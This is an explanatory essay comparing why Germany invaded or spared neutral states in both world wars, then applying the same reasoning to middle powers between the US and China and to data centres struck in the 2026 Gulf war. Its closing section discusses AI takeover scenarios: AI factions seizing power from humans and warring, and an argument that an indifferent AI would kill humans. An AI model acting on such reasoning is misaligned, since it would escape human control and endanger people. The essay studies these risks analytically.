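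The Bergier Commission accepts that the threat to destroy the railway tunnels may have deterred Germany, but thinks other parts of Swiss policy mattered more. It reports that German officials valued the transit route more than Swiss arms or electricity, and almost as much as Swiss financial services.

One piece of evidence about Hitler himself dates from early 1943, when Switzerland and Germany had no trade agreement. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the head of the armed forces command, Wilhelm Keitel, wanted to cut off raw materials to force the Swiss to deliver more. Hitler sided with more moderate ministries. According to a German official's report that March, he wanted to be tough but avoid an open trade war that would drive the Swiss to find alternatives through Italy. This shows that he cared about keeping Swiss deliveries, although the decision concerned a trade dispute,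 not an invasion.

From 1941, the evidence that Switzerland's economic services kept Germany from invading is stronger than the evidence that its army did. German officials recorded their interest in Swiss francs and transit, and much of the Swiss army had been sent home. The franc also became more important once Germany could no longer pay in dollars. The army is a stronger explanation for the summer and autumn of 1940, when the planners of Operation Tannenbaum asked for eleven divisions or more and Switzerland had provided little gold, credit or weaponry. But even then, much more coal was moving through the Alps, and the trade agreement of August 1940 promised further economic services.

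The two explanations also depend on each other. Without a Swiss army that might wreck the tunnels, Germany could have seized the railway and kept it running. Without the trade, Germany would have had more reason to conquer the country. The convertible franc was probably the service that gave Germany the most reason to leave Switzerland independent, because it was valuable to Germany and could not have survived an occupation. But the Swiss National Bank never threatened to withdraw it. The Commission, following Maissen, points out that the bank gave up its best means of bargaining with Germany by treating the gold trade as ordinary business.

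## How well the explanations fit all the neutrals

Each of the five considerations is a convincing explanation for the country where it mattered most. Germany invaded Belgium to use its roads and kept trading with Sweden to get its ore. Explaining every neutral's fate with all five together is harder, so the table below compares them across eight German decisions.

Each consideration scores 0 if it mattered little, 1 if it mattered somewhat and 2 if it mattered a great deal, based on what German planners believed at the time. As in the earlier formula, route value, the risk of enemy entry and resources add to the total, while the cost of entry and the country's value if left alone reduce it. If the total is above zero, the formula predicts a German invasion.

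| Decision | Route value | Risk of enemy entry | Resources | Cost of entry | Value left alone | Total | What Germany did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Invaded |
| Belgium, 1940 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | Invaded |
| Netherlands, 1914 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Stayed out |
| Netherlands, 1940 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +3 | Invaded |
| Norway, 1940 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | +1 | Invaded |
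| Denmark, 1940 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 | Invaded |
| Sweden, summer 1940 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Stayed out |
| Switzerland, autumn 1940 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Stayed out |

The table has no column for the reaction of other powers because it rarely differed between cases. Moltke expected Britain to fight regardless, and by 1940 Britain was already fighting.

The totals match what Germany did in all eight cases, but that is not impressive, because anyone assigning the scores already knows the outcomes and three of the totals depend on a single point. If Belgium in 1914 or Norway had scored one point less, or Sweden one point more, that country's total would not match what Germany did. Norway's narrow +1 does fit the record, because German officers argued over the invasion until the spring. Sweden's score applies to the months after Germany had taken Norway. If Britain had held Norway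 instead, Sweden's risk of enemy entry and its total would both have been 2.

Route value alone sorts the cases just as well. Germany invaded every country that scored 2 in that column and none that scored 1. The other four columns help explain why planners hesitated or changed their minds, but they aren't needed to separate the invaded countries from the spared ones in these eight cases.

### Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Ireland

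Four other neutrals survived the Second World War without being invaded, and none of them influenced the scoring method. Ireland appears twice because both sides had reasons to want it.

| Decision | Route value | Risk of enemy entry | Resources | Cost of entry | Value left alone | Total | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, autumn 1940 (Germany) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | Invasion | Spared |
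| Portugal, 1940–41 (Germany) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | Spared | Spared |
| Turkey, 1941 (Germany) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Spared | Spared |
| Ireland, summer 1940 (Germany) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 | Invasion | Spared |
| Ireland, summer 1940 (Britain) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +2 | Invasion | Spared |

The explanations fail most clearly for Spain. Germany wanted Gibraltar, the British base at the entrance to the Mediterranean, and could reach it by land only through Spain. Hitler met Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, at Hendaye on the French border in October 1940. Franco asked for grain, fuel, weapons and a large part of French North Africa. Hitler could not promise the territory without driving the French colonies towards Britain. In November he ordered preparations for Operation Felix, an attack on Gibraltar with Spanish consent. In December Franco refused to let German troops enter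 in January, and Hitler dropped the plan.

Hitler hoped that Franco would join the war, so he asked for passage through Spain when he might otherwise have taken it by force. The scores don't account for that hope. Spain was also short of food after its civil war and depended on imports that the British navy could stop, so a conqueror would have had to feed it. While it stayed out of the war, Spain supplied Germany with goods including iron ore and tungsten ore, though it sent only a small fraction of the 100,000 workers it had promised, according to VoxEU.

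Hitler gave a further reason in May 1943, when Admiral Karl Dönitz, Raeder's successor, proposed a march through Spain. According to the minutes, Hitler replied that Germany had no first-class divisions to spare and that the Spaniards would fight a guerrilla war behind the German lines. This is better evidence that the difficulty of entry deterred Hitler himself than anything that survives about Switzerland. It raises Spain's cost score to 2 for 1943, but the total is still above zero.

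Germany could reach Portugal only through Spain, so Franco's refusal protected Portugal too. Portugal sold tungsten to both sides and was Britain's oldest ally. The Allies wanted its Azores islands as a base for aircraft protecting convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, and they drew up plans to seize them. In August 1943 Portugal agreed to let Britain use bases there, and British forces arrived that October. A neutral could therefore lend its airfields to a belligerent once the other side was too weak to punish it.

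Turkey was allied with Britain and France from October 1939 but stayed out of the war. By the spring of 1941 German troops stood on its border in Bulgaria and Greece. VoxEU attributes Turkey's safety to the water around it, but this explanation fits Ireland better, since the Turkish straits are less than two kilometres wide at their narrowest. Mountains, poor roads and a large army were probably greater obstacles. Germany also wanted a quiet southern flank while it attacked the Soviet Union, and signed a friendship treaty with Turkey four days before that attack. Turkey sold Germany chromium ore, which it needed for hardened steel, until Allied pressure stopped the trade in April 1944.

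German planners drafted a landing in Ireland in 1940 to accompany the invasion of Britain, but the German navy had lost too many ships off Norway to carry it out. Ireland still scores above zero because the scale for obstacles stops at 2. An obstacle that makes invasion impossible should rule it out, whatever the gains.

Britain's treatment of Ireland is harder to explain. Britain had returned three naval ports to Ireland in 1938, and Churchill wanted them back for the war against German submarines. In June 1940 Britain offered to accept Irish unity in principle if Ireland would join the war, but the Irish leader, Éamon de Valera, refused. Irish neutrality came partly from the violence of the independence struggle and the civil war that followed, according to a chapter on small states and neutrality published by E-IR.

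Britain could manage without the ports. After France fell, British convoys sailed round the north of Ireland, where Britain still had bases. An invasion would also have angered many Americans while Britain depended on their supplies, so leaving out the reaction of other powers was a simplification. Irish and British officers also secretly planned how British troops would come south if German forces landed. Like the Franco-Swiss talks of the First World War, these plans made waiting less dangerous for the great power.

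So the scores are right for Portugal and Turkey but wrongly predict invasions of Spain and Ireland. Guessing that every country would be spared would have been right for all four. Because none of them was invaded, they cannot show whether the scores miss invasions that did happen. Iceland and Finland were both invaded, and both score well above zero. Britain valued Iceland for its position in the Atlantic, feared a German landing there and had almost nothing to lose by invading. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted to push the Finnish border away from Leningrad, worried that another power might attack through Finland and expected an easy campaign.

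### What wider studies found

Annette Baker Fox's *The Power of Small States* (1959), one of the first systematic comparisons, examines how Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain responded to the great powers' wartime demands. Her sample includes failures, which makes it more useful than a study of survivors alone. She found that a small state did best when it could convince a great power that the losses from using force would outweigh the gains, and when the great powers' demands on it conflicted. Small states also tended to give way to whichever side was stronger, adding to its strength. Swedish concessions to Germany in 1940, and to the Allies from 1943, fit this pattern closely.

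Efraim Karsh divided neutral policy into a positive and a negative element, working mainly from the European neutrals of the Second World War. In *The negative component of neutral policy*, Karsh argues that usefulness alone does not always protect a neutral, because a belligerent may invade even for a negligible benefit if it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Denmark and Iceland, for example, had different things to offer, but neither could inflict serious losses on an invader.

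Karsh also thinks location matters most. According to *Innocent Blood* (Bollt, 2021), an essay on why great powers draw small neutrals into their wars, Karsh distinguishes a country near one dominant power from a buffer state, which lies between rivals. Sweden could appease Germany after April 1940 because no other power was close enough to object. Norway and Denmark could not appease both sides that spring. This explains Sweden's behaviour well, but the Netherlands stayed out of the First World War despite lying between Britain and Germany, as did Switzerland between France and Germany. Germany also occupied Denmark, even though it was the only great power on Denmark's border.

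The largest body of evidence comes from Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004), which used event history analysis to estimate how likely a state was to die in a given year if it had survived until then. State death here means that a state loses formal control of its foreign policy to another. After controlling for power, alliances and the change in the world after 1945, Fazal found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival, and violent state death almost ceased after 1945.

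She argues that two rivals might both prefer an independent buffer, but neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first, as in the earlier example with a 20% threshold. The argument is at least as old as the war between Athens and Sparta, when Athens refused to accept the island of Melos as neutral. According to E-IR, even a slight possibility of Melos siding with Sparta alarmed the Athenians. They captured the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

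The publisher's summary of Fazal's later book, *State Death*, allows for rare exceptions when something limits the neighbouring powers' resources or incentives. Germany's shortage of troops in 1916, when it left the Dutch alone, would be one such limit.

Later work partly supports her. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) looked for territorial paths to state death alongside the geographic one. If rivals attack a buffer because they already have a claim on its land, its position may not be the cause. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tested this on a larger set of states, including territories that function as states without diplomatic recognition. It found strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous, and none that territorial disputes explain the danger. Buffer states were also more likely to lose wars. The chapter is part of Lemke's wider study,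 *How States Die*, which finds no relation between a state's strength and its death.

These results support the importance of route value and fear of enemy entry. They are less useful for explaining why one buffer survives and another does not, because the measure puts Belgium and Switzerland in 1914 in the same category. Armies may still be useful to neutrals, despite the weak effect of power. The Dutch army mattered in 1914 because it could cause delay on one particular route, which a national measure of strength would hardly capture.

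*Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (Reiter 1994) compared the threat small powers faced with their own experience in the previous world war as explanations of why they joined or avoided alliances in peacetime. It counted invasion as a failure of neutrality. Experience was a very strong predictor, while threat made little difference and may even have had the opposite effect from the one theory predicts. *Crucible of Beliefs* (Reiter 1996) applied this to NATO. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined after Germany had invaded them, while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland, which had stayed neutral successfully, did not.

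The same habit did harm between the wars. The Dutch and the Norwegians had learned from staying out of the 1914–18 war that neutrality worked, but not what conditions it had depended on. They kept to it even though aircraft had made their territory far more valuable to Germany. Belgium's return to neutrality in 1936 does not fit this pattern, and Reiter attributes it mainly to domestic politics.

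Bollt draws eight factors from earlier studies, including location, economic ties and the skill of the small state's own leaders. He argues for a ninth that the scores leave out, the judgement of the great powers' leaders, and tests it on Belgium in 1870 and 1914, when France and Germany were at war.

In 1870 Bismarck, who ran Prussian foreign policy, took likely British reactions seriously. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, the uncle of the Moltke of 1914, therefore accepted that neutral territory limited him to the ground between Luxembourg and Basel. After the French defeat at Sedan, at least 5,000 French soldiers escaped through Belgium and rejoined the war, which gave Prussia a grievance, but it did not invade. In 1914 the German civilians knew of the plan to march through Belgium and never demanded a change. In France, by contrast, President Raymond Poincaré forbade General Joseph Joffre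 to plan a first strike through Belgium, which Joffre would have liked to make on purely military grounds.

The French comparison is more telling because it concerns the same country at nearly the same time. But Poincaré may have had different incentives rather than better judgement. France hoped for British help and would have risked losing it by entering Belgium, while Moltke expected to fight Britain anyway. Bollt acknowledges that the two wars also differed in other ways. Between them, France had built its fortresses and allied with Russia, and the German armies sent against France had grown sixfold, while Belgium's army had grown by less than half. He concludes that Belgium would have been a more tempting target in 1914 whoever governed Germany.

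### Too few cases, too many causes

Five scores with three possible values each can combine in 243 ways, but the first table has only eight rows. Many other rules would fit those rows equally well, as the success of route value alone shows. The cases also aren't all independent, because Germany invaded Norway and Denmark in one operation and the Netherlands and Belgium in another. The table's five invasions therefore come from three decisions, two of them Hitler's.

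The considerations also affect one another. A harbour that Germany could use against Britain would usually be useful to Britain as well, so route value and fear of enemy entry tend to rise together. Germany's conquest of Norway changed several of Sweden's scores at once.

More cases would help, and Fazal's statistics show that the danger to buffer states is not limited to a few European countries. But a study of hundreds of states has to use rough measures. The best evidence about each separate cause comes from changes within one country and from planners who wrote down what they were weighing. Moltke's reasons for avoiding the Netherlands, for example, are more useful than another dozen scored cases would be.

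### Explanations made after the event

People who know that Germany left the Netherlands alone in 1914 will tend to judge Dutch trade valuable and Dutch roads dispensable. Nine years earlier, Schlieffen wanted the road through Limburg, expected only a Dutch protest and planned a war too short for trade to matter. He would have scored the country +3, with 2 for route value, 1 for resources and zero for the factors against invasion. Moltke, who held the same post and faced the same geography, would have scored it −1. The scores therefore reflect what a particular planner believed, and an outsider in 1913 who did not know which view prevailed could not have predicted with much confidence whether Germany would invade.

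Some people did use this kind of reasoning beforehand, though, and got it right, in forecasts such as the British memorandum of 1911 on Dutch neutrality and Röell's warning of 1933 about the southern Netherlands. These two forecasts are only modest support, since historians are more likely to notice the officers who turned out to be right. The scores failed half the time on the four additional neutrals, which are a fairer check even though their outcomes were also known.

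### Spared or postponed?

Nickels doubts that Sweden deterred Hitler any more than Switzerland did. He argues that Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept Hitler too busy to deal with either country. If he is right, the neutrals' survival until 1945 had more to do with Germany's defeat than with their own policies.

A good deal of evidence suggests that Hitler did not mean to leave Switzerland independent. According to Nickels, he said that such a state "cannot be allowed to continue", and he disliked German-speakers living outside Germany under a democratic government. He said less about Sweden, though he called the Swedes vermin whom a future generation of Germans should destroy, and he expected to find other iron ore in Russia after a victory. But he did not count Sweden among the lands he wanted for German settlement.

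He also said that the Jews would have to leave both countries. The minutes of the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, include 8,000 Jews in Sweden and 18,000 in Switzerland in their total. They also list the Jews of Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the European part of Turkey, so German officials were already counting people in all six of the larger neutrals that survived.

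The evidence is weaker on when or how Hitler would have acted. Most of the remarks come from his talk over meals, which aides wrote down and edited, and he often said things there that he never turned into orders. The formal plans are better evidence for Spain and Turkey. A draft directive of June 1941, on what to do after the expected Soviet defeat, revived the plan to attack Gibraltar. It also provided for an advance through Turkey towards the British positions in the Middle East, by force if the Turks resisted.

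A German victory would have removed many of Germany's reasons for not invading the neutrals. It would have had divisions free, so an invasion would not have delayed other operations. It would no longer have needed Swiss francs to buy tungsten, or Swiss diplomats to visit its captured soldiers. But victory would also have removed some reasons to invade, because with no enemy left nearby, Germany would not have needed a route through Switzerland or feared a British landing in Scandinavia. The remaining reasons to invade would have been mostly ideological, and a government with Hitler's aims might well have acted on those alone.

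Germany would also have had options other than conquest. In September 1914 the German chancellor's office drew up war aims that would have turned Belgium into a vassal state but left the Netherlands outwardly independent while tying it closely to Germany. Hitler might have treated Switzerland or Sweden similarly.

Postponement still helped the neutrals a great deal, because they only had to make an invasion less attractive than Hitler's other campaigns until he lost the war, even if his long-term wishes stayed the same. But the objection does limit what "spared" can mean. Switzerland and Sweden were safe from Germany as long as it had stronger enemies, and their record doesn't show that they would have been safe if Germany had defeated those enemies.

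### What invasion cost the invaded

The Dutch, the Belgians and the Norwegians all lost their independence to Germany in the spring of 1940 and regained it by May 1945. Their populations fared very differently. The figures below are commonly cited estimates, rounded, and the civilian totals include Jews who were murdered.

| Country | Civilian deaths | Share of population | Jews living there in 1940 | Jews murdered | Share of Jews murdered |
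|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 76,000 | 0.9% | 66,000 | 28,000 | just over 40% |
| Netherlands | 200,000 | 2.3% | 140,000 | 102,000 | 73% |
| Norway | 8,000 | 0.3% | 2,100 | 750 | 36% |

The Netherlands lost about eight times as large a share of its civilians as Norway did. About half of the Dutch dead were Jews, and some 20,000 others died in the famine of the war's last winter, when the western Netherlands was still occupied. Many of the Norwegian civilian dead were merchant sailors, who kept sailing for the Allies after Norway surrendered.

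Historians still argue about why Germany murdered a much larger share of the Jews in the Netherlands than in Belgium. They point out that the SS had a stronger position in the Dutch administration, that Dutch population registers were thorough, and that more of Belgium's Jews were recent immigrants, who were often more suspicious of the authorities and quicker to hide. These factors have little to do with why Germany invaded either country.

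Far fewer people died in Denmark, where Germany left the government in office until August 1943. When Germany moved to deport the Danish Jews that October, Danes helped more than 7,000 of them cross to Sweden. The Germans caught about 470, most of whom survived. More than a thousand Norwegian Jews also escaped to Sweden, which could take them in because Germany had never occupied it.

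## Human states between AI-armed powers

Today's closest counterparts to the neutrals of 1940 are countries that lie between the United States and China and do not build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems themselves. Writers on AI policy call the richer ones middle powers, and usually include the EU countries, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states. The United States and China come closest to being AI-armed powers, meaning human-governed states whose military and economic strength rests on advanced AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese ones and three European ones. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. GPU clusters are the linked processors that train and run AI.

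The two powers are not at war, so the law of neutrality does not yet apply between them. In debates about AI, staying neutral usually means buying from both and joining neither side's bloc. This choice also matters for wartime, because a state that already hosts one side's bases and computers cannot simply declare itself neutral when fighting starts.

### Can a country stay out?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that whether countries can stay neutral depends on what the great powers are trying to win. If they treat AI mainly as a weapon, they will share their best models only with a trusted circle, and a middle power will have to pick a patron. To join the circle, it must be hard to replace in the patron's supply chain and able to guard secrets. If they treat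 AI more like oil, they will want customers, and a country with steady earnings can buy from both. Leicht thinks this may be the most stable outcome. The hardest outcome for middle powers would be a mixture, in which the United States restricts access to its best systems while China, about six months behind when he wrote, offers cheaper ones freely. A country that chose the Chinese systems might later find that its security depended on the American ones.

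Sweden and Switzerland bought coal from Germany while still trading with Britain. Coal burned in Zurich was no use to Britain, but a rival power could steal an AI model from a neutral country's data centre and run it anywhere, so AI suppliers have more reason than Germany had to demand loyalty.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, lists four routes for middle powers. They can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with one superpower, pool resources with similar states, or hedge by mixing suppliers. It considers alignment the most coherent choice for many, because it gives quick access to the best systems without the expense of developing them. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital, energy and location to bargain for good terms and was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres.

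Chatham House also warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and loses access to the rival's technology. Chatham House says hedging keeps more options open but demands technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious. It thinks hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which it judges to face no immediate threat to their existence.

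These routes are mainly ways of getting AI. Whether they also keep a country safe depends on what it has that the powers want, and on whether those powers can get it more easily by trade than by force.

### Ore or harbours?

Chip-making has the most in common with Swedish ore. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. Their customers get a steady supply by paying, whereas an invasion would probably stop production. A chip plant is also more fragile than a mine because it depends on foreign machines, materials and engineers. An invader who captured one undamaged might still be unable to run it.

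But Britain was interested in the ore because Germany was getting it. If American export controls keep China from buying the best chips, China loses little when the plants that make them stop. It could then have a motive like Britain's in 1940 to disable the plants, which also give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, so the plants can be only part of its calculation.

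The stakes of an AI race could strengthen this motive. In the earlier example, invading first was justified if the chance of an enemy landing was above 20%, because losing the neutral was five times as bad as seizing it. If control of the plants could decide which power became dominant, losing the neutral might be fifty times as bad, and the threshold would fall to 2%.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes something similar in Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players whose states had fallen behind often started a conflict late in the game to stop a rival from making its dominance permanent. People risk more in a game than they would in office, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

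Data centres are more like Norwegian harbours or Dutch airfields. Computing done for one side is worth nothing to the other, so the other has little to lose by destroying the building. The 1907 Hague convention offers a partial defence, since it lets a neutral leave telegraph cables and wireless equipment open to belligerents if it treats both sides equally. It also forbids a belligerent from using its own pre-war station on neutral soil for purely military purposes, unless the station also serves the public. By analogy, a commercial cloud open to all customers might be lawful, while a server hall reserved for one side's army would not be. Governments have not agreed on how these rules apply to computing.

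Energy falls between the two. A power that wants cheap Gulf electricity for AI usually has to build its data centres there, because electricity is hard to send across an ocean, and its rival can then attack them. Minerals are most like ore, since buyers can ship and stockpile them and often find another mine. Mines would be more tempting to seize if robots could run them, because an occupier would no longer need local miners. The owners could still wreck the machinery first, as Swedish engineers could have done.

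### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which struck back at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby, as AWS confirmed in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service in the Gulf reported disruptions.

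A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April. On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. AWS declined to comment. An American contractor said that the more sensitive government data stays in the United States, but that some contractors' data may have been affected. Iran's Mehr News agency claimed more generally, in a Persian-language analysis, that a data centre serving both economic and military purposes loses its civilian immunity.

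The threats have since widened. In March the Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, including G42, the UAE's main AI company. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and firms in the region to give no "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help attack Iran, as quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Britain and Germany made similar demands of neutral traders in both world wars, though they mostly enforced them with blockades and blacklists.

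It is doubtful that the countries Iran struck were bystanders. According to Kudrin's *The U.S.-Iran War* (2026), the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait all claimed not to be parties to the war, and the UAE promised that nobody would use its territory to attack Iran. In *Gulf States and Iran* (2026), the lawyers Redaelli and Bultrini argue that formal neutrality was not realistic for the Gulf states, because it would have meant closing the American bases and interning the troops. They class such hosts as non-belligerents, as long as the hosts do not join the fighting. In their view, merely letting a base support the war does not entitle the other side to use force against the host. The second part of their analysis, *Gulf States and Iran* (Opinio Juris, 2026), argues that even if attacks are launched from the base, strikes on the host's other infrastructure are much harder to justify than strikes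 on the base itself.

The UAE may itself have been a belligerent. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the country had secretly carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran from the first days of the war, some in retaliation for Iranian attacks on Emirati oil and gas sites (summarised in Aydogan 2026, *UAE conducted dozens of airstrikes against Iran during weeks-long war*). Bahrain hosts the American Fifth Fleet. Neither resembles Sweden or Switzerland, which kept out of alliances and refused foreign bases because, as Transcend's *Gulf Limbo* points out, these would have made their neutrality not credible in wartime. So the strikes on the UAE and Bahrain are evidence of what can happen to a partner of one side, but how a strict neutral with its own data centres would be treated remains untested.

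The strikes show a limit to the protection a state gets from being hard to invade. Nobody invaded Bahrain or the UAE, so both were spared in the sense used for the world wars. But Iran only wanted to stop its enemy from using the buildings, and it could do that with drones, so an army able to repel a landing would have made no difference.

Construction has mostly continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf. The UAE is considering whether to spread its planned five-gigawatt campus across the country so that each strike would do less damage. Nets, jammers and air defences also help, but they reduce profits. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who criticised American data centres in the region before the war, calls them "soft targets".

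### If one power outgrows the rest

Germany had beaten France in 1940 but still had to choose between campaigns, and this limit protected the neutrals. A leader in AI might escape such limits. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers the effects of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If growth instead gets faster and faster, a country with a small lead pulls further ahead, and might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, adds that the leader would have to be trying hard to outgrow the others.

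Segal argues that middle powers may never catch up if AI systems can speed up AI development, though he warns that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every field, is not guaranteed.

The table applies the five considerations to two stages of such a race.

| Consideration | Two powers roughly level | One power far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Route value | Bases, cables and sites for data centres | Falls, because the leader has less need to reach an enemy |
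| Risk of enemy entry | High where a country's chip plants could decide the race | Falls once the rival cannot compete |
| Resources | Usually cheaper to buy than to seize | Matter less to a huge economy, though land stays scarce |
| Cost of entry | High, since the rival may respond and troops are needed elsewhere | Falls, especially if machines replace soldiers |
| Value left alone | High for suppliers that nobody can replace | Falls as the leader makes the goods itself |

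Every consideration weakens in the last column, so the outcome depends on which weaken fastest. Suppose that by invading a neutral the leader would lose 10, counting the fighting, the lost trade and other powers' reactions, and gain 4. Half of the gain comes from mines and factories, and half from aims that growth does not satisfy, such as removing a government that might build dangerous AI. Now let the leader double in size each year while the neutral stands still, so that the losses and the material gains both halve in importance each year. After one year the leader would lose 5 and gain 3. After two years both figures are 2.5, and after three it would lose 1.25 and gain 2.25. The leader would then gain more than it lost by invading, even though its government has not become more hostile.

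If the leader wanted only mines and factories, its gains from invading would shrink as fast as the costs, so it would never have a reason to invade. A neutral's safety would then depend mainly on the leader's aims, as Switzerland's would have after a German victory. Delay helped the neutrals of 1940, but a leader that pulls further ahead each year may find invasion easier the longer it waits.

The leading AI power might not need to invade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". A weak state could keep its borders but have to accept the leader's terms on everything else.

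Other countries might try to prevent this while they still can. A reader commenting on the forum version of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* claims that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, unless the others attacked it or cut off its trade. Spying would not close the gap, because eventually no human would know the secrets. If this is right, the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines have power over the race, and the leader has a reason to secure those countries before they use that power.

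### Bargaining before the gap opens

Choosing a patron looks riskier if one power may become too strong to challenge. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls this choice the "Vassal's Wager": a state allies with one superpower and hopes it will respect the state's sovereignty if it wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war with its rival. Even then, if the patron won decisively and broke its word, its ally would have no stronger power to turn to. Sweden, by contrast, could reduce its exports to Germany in 1944 because Germany was losing.

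The usual reply is that a state under threat needs help now. Chatham House recommends written guarantees of access and keeping a way out, but a way out is useful only while there is another superpower to join. The paper on preventing superintelligence instead proposes that middle powers make a binding agreement to stop anyone from building it, without at first waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. These countries would have to act together while each is tempted to make its own deal with a superpower.

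Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a two-stage plan. In the first stage, middle powers use American dependence on them to demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They would host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would threaten to side with China, ultimately by selling it chips and chip-making equipment instead of selling them to the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now consider.

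A credible threat to side with China might protect a supplier but could also endanger it. Norway was in more danger once each side thought the other might gain from its territory, and a Dutch or Taiwanese government that openly prepared to switch sides would give Washington a motive to deny China what that country supplies. The threat is safer if many suppliers make it together, because the United States could not replace or coerce them all at once.

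Forethought also suggests that allies could eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if the United States cut off their access. This resembles the charges in the Swiss tunnels, except that Switzerland could mine its own railways without asking Germany, while the allies would need the American government's agreement.

The second stage covers the case where the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Middle powers would insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would give up little that it wants, since it could still grow rich and defend itself. But the promise would bind only if no later president could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Forethought accepts that this would mean permanently handing military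 and political power to an AI, which Americans might find insane. US allies would also struggle to check that the restriction held. They would have to judge whether humans and their other AI systems could defeat this one, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

Forethought wants the middle powers to start with smaller demands because their leverage shrinks as the gap grows. These demands include openness about the rules that govern powerful AI in the American government, and military AI that obeys international law.

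## Human beings between warring AI factions

Middle powers can bargain with the United States and China because both have human governments that need things other countries make. Some researchers worry about a later stage, in which AI systems have taken power from humans and then fight one another. An AI faction is one or more AI systems pursuing their own ends outside human control. If two such factions went to war, human beings would be bystanders, somewhat as the Swiss and the Swedes were in the world wars.

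No war between AI factions has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple calculations and a few researchers' guesses at probabilities. Humans between the factions would already have lost most of their power, so the main question for them, unlike for the neutral states, is whether they would stay alive.

Switzerland and Sweden came through a war between much stronger powers, which might suggest that weak bystanders can survive. To apply this to humans between AI factions, one has to assume that:

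1. humans can make an attack on them costly;
2. humans offer the factions something that trade gets more cheaply than seizure;
3. human territory is off the route between the factions;
4. each faction expects the other to leave humans alone;
5. leaving humans alone does not slow the war effort.

Some neutral states survived without meeting all five conditions. Ireland survived even though Germany had almost no trade with it to lose, because Germany could not get an army across the sea. So humans might be safe if just one or two conditions held strongly. Researchers have argued most about the last of the five.

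### Would a war kill more people than a takeover?

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI indifferent to humans would probably kill them. The AI could use the energy in plants and animals, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove humans, since they could build another superintelligence.

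Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), replied in a comment that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. If that is right, even a very weak wish to keep humans alive would outweigh the gain.

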